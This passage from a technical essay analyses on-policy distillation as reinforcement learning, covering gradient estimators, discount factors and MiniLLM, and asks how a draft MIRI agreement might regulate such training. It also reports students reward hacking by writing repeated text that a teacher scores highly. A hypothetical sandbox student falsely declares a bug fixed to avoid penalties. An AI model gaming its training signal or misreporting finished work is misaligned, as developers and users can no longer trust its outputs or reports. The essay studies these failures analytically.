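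$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid s_t)\Big] + H(p_\theta),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the student's rollouts are. The first term is an ordinary reward, because the teacher's log probability for a given token in a given state stays fixed throughout training. The second term is a bonus for variety, which many reinforcement learning algorithms also use. Without it, the student would collapse onto the single text that the teacher finds most likely. For this reason, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call on-policy distillation "a special entropy-regularized finite horizon RL problem". ("Finite horizon" means that each rollout ends after a limited number of steps.)

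It is also possible to go in the other direction and describe reinforcement learning as distillation. Suppose a program gives rollout $y$ a task reward $R(y)$ and subtracts $\tau$ times the reverse KL between the student and a reference model $p_0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0) = -\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi^*(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}.$$

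So reinforcement learning with this penalty is equivalent to distilling from $\pi^*$, a teacher that nobody has built. In the sandbox, suppose the reference model rounds the page count up half the time and pads the list the other half. If passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the implied teacher rounds up 88% of the time. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) builds on this link between reverse-KL distillation and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and Thinking Machines cites the link as a reason the two methods fit together well.

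The objectives are equivalent in form, but their information comes from different sources. In reinforcement learning, someone has to run the tests to find out how the implied teacher would score an edit, whereas a real teacher can score an edit that nobody has tested.

### The gradient over a whole rollout

The reinforcement learning view depends partly on what a policy-gradient update does with the teacher's scores. Call the student's disagreement with the teacher on one token its cost,

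$$c_t = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{q(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

which is the Thinking Machines advantage with the sign flipped. The reverse KL over a whole rollout is the expected sum of these costs:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Changing the parameters $\theta$ affects $L$ in two ways. It changes how likely the student is to write each text, and it changes the student's probability inside each cost. The second effect averages out to zero, because the probabilities of all possible texts must always add up to 1. Only the first effect remains:

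$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t'} c_{t'}\Big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

This multiplies the update for every token by the costs of the whole rollout. But a token cannot affect costs that came before it, and the terms that pair a token with an earlier cost also average out to zero. Removing them gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\underbrace{c_t}_{\text{immediate}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t'>t}c_{t'}}_{\text{later}}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

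The immediate term makes a token less likely if the student gives it a higher probability than the teacher does. The later term makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to disagreement later in the text. The immediate term corresponds to the copying term that GKD keeps, and the later term to the policy-gradient term that it drops, apart from whether the disagreements over a text are summed or averaged.

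Reinforcement learning programs usually weight later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward $k$ steps after a token counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma=1$ the program uses the full gradient above, and with $\gamma=0$ it uses only the immediate term. Thinking Machines sets $\gamma=0$, saying that higher values would be more mathematically correct but did not improve results in practice.

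The immediate term has another interpretation. Hold one state $s$ fixed and average over the tokens that the student might write there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid s)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient that GKD would use with reverse KL in a state the student has already reached. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) derives the same result. On fresh samples, the policy-gradient version at zero discount and the supervised version with reverse KL make the same update on average. They have the same objective but estimate its gradient differently. The updates match only approximately if training reuses rollouts from an earlier version of the student, and they don't match if the supervised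 version uses forward KL.

### One gradient, several estimators

The three possible edits to the page count show how different the estimates can look. The teacher gives these edits probabilities of 3%, 2% and 95%. Each of the first three rows below shows how the logits would change if the student sampled one of the edits (leaving out the learning rate). The last row averages these changes, weighted by how often the student samples each edit.

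| Sampled edit | Chance | Change to "pad" | Change to "cut" | Change to "round up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the list | 60% | −1.20 | +1.17 | +0.03 |
| Cut the list short | 39% | +1.78 | −1.81 | +0.03 |
| Round up | 1% | −2.73 | −1.78 | +4.51 |
| Average | | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

The last row equals the update from matching the teacher's full probabilities with reverse KL. The single-sample updates are many times larger than their average because they mostly cancel out. With few samples, the student mainly shifts probability back and forth between the two wrong edits.

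The table also weakens one argument for keeping the two versions in separate categories, which is that the full-probability version is supervised because it gives the student the answer. The student barely moves towards that answer. On these numbers, reverse KL raises the logit for rounding up by only 0.07 even when the program uses the teacher's full probabilities, because it weights each edit by the student's own probability. Forward KL would raise it by 0.94. The weak correction therefore comes mostly from the direction of the KL and would remain if the program stopped sampling.

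Developers still have good reasons to want less noise. *KL for a KL* (2026) describes the sampled-token method as policy-gradient reinforcement learning and attributes unstable training to the high variance of its estimates. Using the whole vocabulary removes the noise from sampling a token, but needs far more memory on long rollouts. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) found that, early in training on mathematics, the most negative 1% of token scores accounted for about 96% of the estimated total update size. Their method sets a lower limit on the negative scores and, later in training, skips tokens about which the student is already confident. With one teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation lowered a student's average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 44.4 to 35.1, while their version raised it to 47.0.

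As a compromise, *top-k* estimators compare student and teacher on only the $k$ most likely tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that, in successful runs, the tokens in both models' top-k lists held 97–99% of the probability, so the comparison seems to leave out little. But when the models disagree badly, it matters whose list is used. Suppose the program keeps the student's top two edits, padding and cutting, and rescales each model's probabilities to add up to 1. The student's probabilities become 61% and 39%, and the teacher's 60% and 40%. The measured gap is nearly zero, although the student almost never writes the right answer. With the teacher's top two edits, rounding up and padding, the gap is about 3.3.

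*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's list for this comparison. Its method averaged 41.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 36.4 for sampled tokens. Much of that difference came from mismatches in how the two models split text into tokens. Masking the problematic tokens in both methods brought the scores to 41.5 and 40.7. The remaining gap may also be partly due to a change in how the student sampled its rollouts.

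The disagreements over top-k lists are about how best to approximate one gradient. The lists introduce bias because they ignore the remaining tokens. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes to correct this by also using the token the student sampled, which recovers the missing part on average. It isn't clear that the correction is worth making. Fu and colleagues tested two corrected estimators of this general kind, and both did worse than their biased one, by a wide margin when training also included a household text game. *REVO* (2026) reports that top-k did not beat plain sampling in its experiments.

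The sampled version does need reinforcement learning machinery in one practical sense. If a programmer differentiated the sampled loss directly, the teacher's log probability would vanish from the gradient because it doesn't depend on the student's parameters, and the student would learn nothing from the teacher. Helwig explains that verl therefore treats the score as a fixed reward inside a policy-gradient update, and rejects settings that would differentiate the simplest sampled loss directly. verl also has a switch between the policy-gradient and directly differentiated versions. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) likewise treats them as two routes within one family of methods.

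### A choice that matters two steps later

The full gradient is a different matter, because the later term can change what the student learns to do. Suppose each rollout has two steps. In the first, the student chooses A, rewriting the paging function from scratch, or B, changing a single line. Student and teacher both choose each with probability 0.5. In the second, the model picks between two ways of carrying out its plan:

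| | Student | Teacher | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (A or B) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |
| Second choice, after A | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.76 |
| Second choice, after B | Same as teacher | Same as student | 0 |

With a discount factor of zero, the update doesn't change the first choice, because the student and teacher already agree on it. It corrects only the second choice after A.

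With a discount of 1, the update to the first choice also takes later divergence into account. Choosing A leads to an average later divergence of 1.76, and choosing B leads to none. Before scaling by the learning rate, the expected update lowers the logit for A by 0.44 and raises the logit for B by the same amount. If the student never improved at the second step, the full objective would be lowest when it chose A only 15% of the time. Its first-step probabilities would then differ from the teacher's, but the total divergence would fall from 0.88 to 0.53 because the student would reach the difficult state less often.

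The later term therefore makes the student consider the consequences of its actions without any task reward. These consequences are future disagreements with the teacher, which need not be failures. The student learns to avoid A even if both ways of rewriting the function pass all the tests. But it does learn to choose actions based on where they lead, and Bengio and colleagues' concern about long-horizon reinforcement learning was largely about this kind of training.

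The later term also requires trial and error, unlike the immediate term. At the first state, the teacher can give its probabilities for A and B before the student tries either, so the program can calculate the zero-discount update exactly. But those probabilities don't show how the student will behave after A, so to estimate the later term, the program has to let the student continue and observe what happens. This makes the case for calling the method reinforcement learning much stronger with the later term than without it.

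The distinction is temporary for a student with enough capacity and practice. Once the student learns to match the teacher after A, the later loss disappears, and both versions end with the student choosing A half the time. But the distinction can persist for small students, which often cannot match their teachers everywhere. The full update also sends the student to A less often, so it gets less practice where it needs to improve.

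With more than one teacher, the full objective and token-by-token matching can favor different students, even if the student has unlimited capacity. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best student under the full objective weights each token by the continuations available after it. Suppose two equally weighted teachers both choose A half the time and agree on what follows B. After A, one gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. By the theorem, the best student chooses A 37.5% of the time, whereas matching the teachers one token at a time would keep it at 50%. This could matter for developers who merge specialist models, but only if several teachers score the same rollout, not if each task has a single teacher.

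### MiniLLM kept the later term

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presented a policy-gradient version of on-policy distillation two years before Thinking Machines. Its method splits the gradient into the same two parts, immediate and later, and keeps the later one. It calculates the immediate part exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary, and estimates the later part by sampling what the student writes next.

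Gu and colleagues noticed that the later part of the gradient encouraged short answers, and in the extreme led the student to write nothing. The expected disagreement in any state is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so each additional token can only add to the expected total. A student that stops writing avoids all later disagreement. In the sandbox, a student could similarly learn to declare the bug fixed after one command, even with no reward for giving up, if the penalty for stopping unexpectedly was smaller than the disagreement it avoided. MiniLLM reduces the problem by dividing the later disagreement by the number of remaining tokens.

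Gu and colleagues also found that students, especially small ones, sometimes wrote repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. They call this reward hacking, the standard term in reinforcement learning for getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. To limit it, they sampled from a mixture of teacher and student with a 20% weight on the teacher, so the teacher chose about one token in five. DAgger mixes teacher and student in the same way.

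Thinking Machines, by contrast, calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the student's behaviour a high probability. That is true, but a teacher can also assign a high probability to bad text once the text has gone wrong. Fu and colleagues found a student stuck in a loop at zero discount while the teacher kept giving the repeated text a high probability, presumably because the next repetition was easy to predict. In another example, the student had effectively reached its answer, and the teacher still gave higher probability to words that continued the reasoning. At zero discount, this looks more like copying a teacher whose predictions have become a poor guide than like steering towards text that easily scores well, though with the later term the student can do both.

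The rest of MiniLLM also closely resembles reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues compare their pipeline to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model first learns from demonstrations and then trains on a reward based on human preferences. MiniLLM begins with supervised fine-tuning, then collects 256 student texts at a time and makes four passes over them, limiting how far each update can move the student. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues derive nearly the same objective from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and trains a student to maximise it. The teacher's logits replace the expert's estimates of long-run value, and the inferred reward, summed over the whole text, is approximately the teacher's log probability for that text.

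MiniLLM also worked fairly well. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, it scored 76.4 on an instruction-following test graded by GPT-4, compared with 73.6 for fine-tuning on the teacher's text and 79.0 for the teacher itself. The two training methods differ in which model generates the training text, the direction of the KL and how they treat later losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the term for later losses helped.

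### Why developers usually leave it out

The main argument against the later term is that it makes the gradient noisy, because the update for each token includes the cost of everything the student wrote afterwards, most of which has little to do with that token. Fu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the variance, assuming that the costs and gradients for single tokens are limited in size. For a rollout of $T$ tokens, the bound grows as $T^2$ at zero discount and as $T^4$ for the full gradient. These are worst cases, and real training may be much less noisy. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) raises the same objection about variance, along with MiniLLM's problem with length.

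Fu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a model moves a point along a line. In one task, the point starts at +2 and the target is −3. The other task is its mirror image. They trained a teacher for each task with reinforcement learning, then distilled both teachers into one student with about 4,000 parameters, using discounts from 0 to 1. With a discount of 0, the student moved towards the targets in all three repetitions, but with a discount of 1, it often drifted away and settled elsewhere. In several runs with high discounts, the variance of the gradient stayed at least ten times higher than in runs with low discounts.

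This is good evidence that the plain full gradient can fail even on a very easy problem, but weaker evidence that considering later costs is a bad idea. Noisy long-term rewards are a decades-old problem in reinforcement learning, and the estimator in this experiment omits a standard remedy, which is to subtract a prediction of the later cost and train only on the difference.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports contrary evidence from a larger experiment, which distilled a model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. Methods that used the gradient for the whole sequence reduced the KL faster than methods that treated each token separately, and techniques for reducing variance made a large difference. The experiment measured KL over whole texts, the quantity the full gradient targets, so the result doesn't show that the student became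 better at any task. But it suggests that the later term is usable at realistic scale and that Thinking Machines' failure to see an improvement may not generalise.

Zhang proposes adding a second network that learns to predict later disagreement from each state, though he presents this as a hypothesis, not a tested method. Such networks, called value functions or critics, are standard in many reinforcement learning systems. If the idea worked, developers would have a reason to raise the discount above zero. The student, teacher and rollout format could stay the same, and the run would still have no task reward, but it would now train the student to account for the predicted long-term consequences of its actions.

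## The case for ruling on compute, capability or interaction instead of the algorithm

Since a supervised learning program and a reinforcement learning program can make the same update on average, a developer could avoid a ban on one by writing the other. People who hold the third view conclude that the rule should not name an algorithm. It could instead depend on how much computation the run uses, what the finished model can do, or whether the model acts in an environment while it trains.

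Scher and colleagues give two reasons for this approach in their draft agreement, though they aren't writing about distillation. They define AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new methods that fall outside its wording. They also favour numerical limits because these leave governments less room to argue about what a word means. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

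Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise thinks that the choice of training technique matters much less than how the developer defines the score that training improves. This only partly supports the third view, because passing the tests and agreeing with a teacher are different scores. An inspector who accepted his point would still want to read the training recipe to see which score was used.

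### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their November 2025 draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, so the draft is an example of how someone might write such a rule rather than existing law.

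The draft defines a *training run* as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. DAgger, GKD, the Thinking Machines recipe and behaviour cloning all fit this definition, so an inspector would not have to decide which of them are reinforcement learning. Prompting doesn't count, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

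*Post-training* means any training run after a model's pre-training, plus any training at all of a model that existed before the agreement. On-policy distillation of a language model is therefore post-training. The draft then sets three thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications):

| Threshold | Operations | Effect | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
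| Monitored | $10^{22}$ | The run needs a report and approval | About a week |
| Post-training limit | $10^{23}$ | No post-training above this | About ten weeks |
| Training limit | $10^{24}$ | No training above this | About two years |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and the times are for chips running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility.

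The separate limit for post-training exists because of models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations, and many of them were free to download. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop people from using these models, but think it is feasible to stop people from changing them much.

Before a run above the monitored threshold starts, the developer must submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

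### A list of approved techniques

The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. The draft therefore uses compute to decide which runs the inspectors see, and the list to decide which techniques those runs may use. An earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It book website had the same three numbers but no list, and it let a developer treat 30 days of silence from the authority as approval unless the authority had asked for more time.

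The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. They designed the list to detect that research, not to catch agents. An unfamiliar algorithm in a training run would be evidence that somebody had done such research, so the standard reinforcement learning methods of 2025 could well be on the list. The draft lets the technical body decide what the list contains.

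An approved list does have an advantage over a ban on named methods. A method that is hard to classify may escape a ban, but under an approved list it is prohibited until somebody adds it. The technical body would only need to decide whether to allow on-policy distillation, not whether it is reinforcement learning.

The wording of the entry would still matter a lot. "On-policy distillation" could mean the version with a discount factor of zero, the version that trains the student to avoid later disagreement, or a run in verl that adds a task reward by default. Someone worried about long-term planning might want to allow only the first. The list would then have to specify discount factors and reward terms, which brings back much of the detail that the third view was meant to avoid.

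### Sixty times below the threshold

The approved list applies only above the monitored threshold, and a useful distillation run can be far smaller than that. Thinking Machines reports that its run on mathematics problems used $8.4\times10^{19}$ operations for the teacher and $8.2\times10^{19}$ for the student:

$$8.4\times10^{19} + 8.2\times10^{19} = 1.66\times10^{20}, \qquad \frac{10^{22}}{1.66\times10^{20}} \approx 60.$$

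The run was about 1/60 of the monitored threshold and 1/600 of the post-training limit. At the speeds assumed in the table, 16 H100s would finish it in about three hours. Under the draft, anyone could do this without a report, an approval or a check against the list.

Other ways of counting don't change the conclusion. Thinking Machines calculated the teacher's share for a model with 32 billion parameters but used one with 8 billion, so the true total is probably closer to $10^{20}$. Adding the student's earlier supervised fine-tuning, including the compute a teacher used to write the examples, brings the total to about $1.4\times10^{21}$, or about a seventh of the threshold.

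But this run is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to train an agent. The student had 8 billion parameters and solved mathematics problems, without a sandbox or a long series of commands. The compute needed for distillation grows roughly in proportion to model size and the number of tokens. A run with a student and teacher ten times as large and six times as many tokens would reach the monitored threshold. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method in post-training, and some of their runs may well be that large.

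A second example suggests that the hardware can also be modest. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a run on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, roughly the size at which the draft would require monitoring of the cluster. The run trained a 35-billion-parameter student to reason more briefly, using a teacher's scores and no task reward, and this student wasn't learning to be an agent either.

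### When the teacher has already paid

Compute can stand in for capability because more capable models have generally needed larger training runs, but distillation weakens that link. The student in the sandbox needs little compute to learn because somebody has already used the compute needed to produce a teacher that can fix bugs. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that a breakthrough in the use of fine-tuning could threaten the agreement with little notice.

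They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The technical body could lower the thresholds to keep up. But if distillation's compute needs fall at the same rate, a run that starts 60 times below the threshold will stay 60 times below it.

A defender of compute limits can answer that the limits apply to teachers too. If nobody may train a new teacher with more than $10^{24}$ operations, low-compute distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, at least if students don't go far beyond their teachers. This answer seems right if the goal is to stop the most advanced models from improving, which is what Scher and colleagues mainly want. It is less reassuring if the goal is to keep small models from becoming capable agents, because the draft lets people keep running existing large models, including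 to score a student's transcripts.

Aguirre would close this gap by counting the compute used to train the larger model as part of the distilled model's compute. He puts GPT-4 at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so a student distilled from it would start at that figure, and another $1.7\times10^{20}$ would barely change the total. In his example of how the United States might begin, developers would have to register runs above $10^{25}$ operations.

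This accounting covers the agent trained with little compute, but it also covers many other models. A tiny model that learned from GPT-4 to summarise news articles would have the same count as one that learned to write software unattended. Lowering the threshold sixtyfold would have a different drawback, because a three-hour job on a university cluster would then need the approval of two governments. Scher and colleagues chose $10^{22}$ partly so that hobbyists wouldn't exceed the threshold by accident.

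### Ruling on what the model can do

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Scher and Thiergart made a similar compromise a year earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They thought the ideal might be for an international body to approve a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, but judged that the field didn't yet understand AI safety well enough. They used pre-training compute as a proxy and noted that agreements might later need to cover post-training, as the 2025 draft does.

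A capability rule must also define the capability. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That may be the right thing to forbid, but no inspector could test for that ability directly, so the draft relies on compute thresholds to enforce the ban.

Aguirre defines autonomy more practically. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts if somebody could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars, robots and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not. "Passive" systems, at the other end of the spectrum, can do very little of this without direct human control, even after modest modification.

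These definitions depend on the finished system, not on how it learned. If the sandbox student can work through fifty commands and fix a bug unattended, it is probably strongly autonomous, whether it learned from test results, a teacher's scores or the teacher's own transcripts. A model that learned to answer mathematics questions through reinforcement learning probably isn't, unless someone could easily turn it into an agent. That condition is hard to apply to language models. Connecting one to a command line takes little work, but the model may then perform badly, and Aguirre sets no score at which autonomy becomes strong.

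Bengio, Cohen and colleagues were concerned with long-term planning, which is different from autonomy. A trading bot that acts without oversight and looks only a few seconds ahead would count as autonomous under Aguirre's definition but not as a long-term planner. A student trained with a discount factor of zero could still be a long-term planner if it copied a teacher that plans. So the choice of definition can matter as much as the choice between a capability rule and an algorithm rule.

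Aguirre's proposed regulations combine autonomy with generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (matching human experts at the system's best tasks). Training a system strong in only one of the three would face no requirements. Developers would have to register the training of a system strong in two. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training. If such a system also used more than $10^{27}$ operations in training, it would be prohibited until countries agreed to lift the cap.

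Suppose a developer starts with a language model that is general but neither autonomous nor as good as an expert. Distillation from a capable agent might make it autonomous, in which case the developer would have to register the run. Because the registration requirement applies to training, the developer would have to know in advance that the student would become autonomous. The same prediction problem led Scher and colleagues to use compute.

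The problem may be easier for distillation than for pre-training, because the teacher already exists and an inspector could test it to get a rough forecast for the student. The forecast would be too high if the student is too small to learn everything, and too low if it surpasses the teacher. Testing copies of the student during training would catch some of these errors.

Another way to handle the uncertainty is to make developers bear the risk. Aguirre would hold them strictly liable for harm caused by systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. They could avoid this liability by showing, in a safety case approved by an agency or accredited auditor, that their system is weak, narrow, passive or safe. Scher and colleagues, though, think any test of a finished model comes late. They argue that once a dangerous model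 exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, and they expect this to require more invasive monitoring.

### Ruling on interaction

An interaction rule would cover a training run if the student acts in an environment and trains on what happens, with or without a task reward. It would cover the sandbox student's run, because the student's commands change the repository and their output affects what it does next. It would not cover the run of the mathematics student at Thinking Machines, because that student only extends its own text. The rule would target practice at acting, which is much of what distinguishes agentic reinforcement learning from other reinforcement learning. An inspector could apply it before knowing how capable the student will become.

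The draft agreement doesn't use interaction to decide which training runs to monitor or forbid. Its definition of AI mentions "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains", but only as one of several alternatives, alongside cognition, planning and learning. Aguirre's categories come closer to using interaction, since autonomy is partly about taking actions. But they depend on what the system can do after training, so a student could qualify without ever having interacted with an environment.

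An interaction rule alone would cover far too much. It would apply to the student that learned to steer a kart with DAgger and to a robot arm learning to stack boxes, because both interact constantly with their environments. Scher and colleagues evidently don't regard this kind of training as dangerous in itself, because they list self-driving vehicles among activities the technical body could exempt. A rule could avoid most of these cases by covering interaction only when the student is a general-purpose model.

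Evasion is harder to deal with. A developer could collect all the rollouts in advance, as He and colleagues did, and then train on a cluster with no sandbox attached. A broader rule might cover any run whose data came from a model acting in an environment. But that rule would also cover behaviour cloning, because the teacher acted in the sandbox to produce its demonstrations. It would then no longer distinguish a student trained on its own rollouts from one trained only on the teacher's.

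A narrower version would cover only transcripts produced by the student or an earlier copy of it. This would include the runs by He and colleagues and exclude ordinary behaviour cloning, but it would require trustworthy records of which model produced each transcript. It would also treat two students differently even though both may end up as equally capable agents, which is hard to justify unless acting in the environment gives a student something it could not get from recorded demonstrations.

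## What theory says interaction adds to recorded demonstrations

For about a decade, theorists had a standard reason to think a student gains something from acting that it can't get from recordings: DAgger's error bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the older bound for behaviour cloning grows with the square of that length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this gap came from earlier analyses of behaviour cloning rather than from the method itself.

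### Two worst cases that cannot coincide

Suppose a cloned student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task. If the mistakes fall at random, about 63% of runs contain at least one, and each mistake may spoil the rest of the run. But this student would also get an action wrong in about 63% of the teacher's demonstrations, so even a few demonstrations would show that it fits badly. If the student instead gets one run in 100 wrong from start to finish and the rest exactly right, a small set of demonstrations could easily miss the problem, but the student averages only one mistake per run. The $T^2$ bound combines an error rate that a small set of demonstrations would miss only if the mistakes were clustered and damage that would occur only if they were scattered.

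Foster and colleagues avoid this by counting runs that contain a disagreement, instead of counting individual steps. The student and teacher visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. This removes the classical worry that the student's states differ from the teacher's. If the total reward for a run is between 0 and $R$, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most $R$ times that chance.

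Now suppose the student trains on $n$ demonstrations with the log loss, which is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the student could end up with, and $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much it has to learn. The length of the task, $T$, does not appear. In the sandbox, where an attempt either passes the tests or doesn't, $R$ is 1. A developer would need no more demonstrations for bugs that take 200 steps to fix than for bugs that take 20, as long as the longer ones weren't also harder to learn.

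This removes much of the classical case for interaction, but it depends on several assumptions. One of the policies in $\Pi$ must behave exactly like the teacher. The student must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it had a separate rule for each step, each demonstration would give each rule only one example, and DAgger would keep its advantage when the teacher can recover from mistakes. Finally, $R$ must stay fixed as tasks lengthen. If every step can have a cost of up to 1, then $R$ can be as large as $T$ and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. That is still about as good as DAgger's guarantee in typical cases.

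Foster and colleagues prove that, on a task with two states and two actions in which mistakes are easy to undo, no method, interactive or not, can guarantee a shortfall from the teacher's performance below a constant times $T/n$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already proved a similar result without assuming that the teacher can recover from mistakes: in the worst case, questioning the teacher gives no improvement over behaviour cloning. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows, also without this assumption, that the data requirement of one DAgger variant is no worse than behaviour cloning's.

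Language models usually sample their words at random, and a random teacher is harder to match. The extra cost then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step has its own cost, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with $T^2$. But Foster and colleagues prove that interaction can't improve on these rates in general either.

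Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps while keeping the total reward on the same scale. The gap between the cloned student and its teacher stayed about the same for the robot and shrank slightly in the game. The gap grew in a task of closing nested brackets, apparently because longer strings need a more complicated teacher. The students had the same network design as their teachers, so these experiments show little about students that are too small to copy their teachers.

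### A teacher that slips

In practice, developers often find that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning on the teacher's text, even when the student and teacher have the same design. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation: the teacher makes mistakes, and the student ought to match the teacher it would have been without them. At each step, their teacher takes its proper action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

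$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

Suppose the sandbox teacher mistakenly deletes the only copy of the repository on step 5 of a recording. The remaining 195 steps show nothing about how to fix the bug. If the student is acting instead, the same mistake spoils only one label, because the student's action decides what happens next. Over many visits to similar states, the correct action is the most common label, so the student can learn to prefer it.

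Here, interaction stops the teacher's mistakes from ruining the rest of the lesson, whereas Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to deal with the student's mistakes.

Sriraman and colleagues measure error by how far the student's runs differ from those of the error-free teacher, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of runs) to 1 (no overlap). For a target error of $\varepsilon$, their theorems give these data requirements, leaving out constant factors:

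| Error-free teacher | Recordings only | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same choice | $\dfrac{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)^{T+2}}$ | $\dfrac{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)^{2}}$ |
| May choose at random | $\dfrac{(1-\eta)^{-T}-1}{\eta(1-\eta)}\cdot\dfrac{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{T^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$ |

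The top row's formula for interaction applies when the noise is spread thinly over many actions. If the noise makes particular wrong actions more likely than others, the student needs more data. Both formulas for recordings have the task length $T$ in an exponent, because the chance that a whole demonstration contains no slips is $(1-\eta)^T$. With interaction, the amount of data needed either grows with $T^2$ or doesn't depend on $T$.

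For a 10% slip rate, 200 steps and a target error of 0.1, the requirements are as follows, with every number multiplied by $\log|\Pi|$:

| Error-free teacher | Demonstrations needed | Student rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same choice | 17 billion | 12 |
| May choose at random | 1.6 trillion | 4.9 million |

Without slips, 10 demonstrations (again times $\log|\Pi|$) would be enough in the top row. So a 10% slip rate barely affects the interactive student but makes the recordings practically useless.

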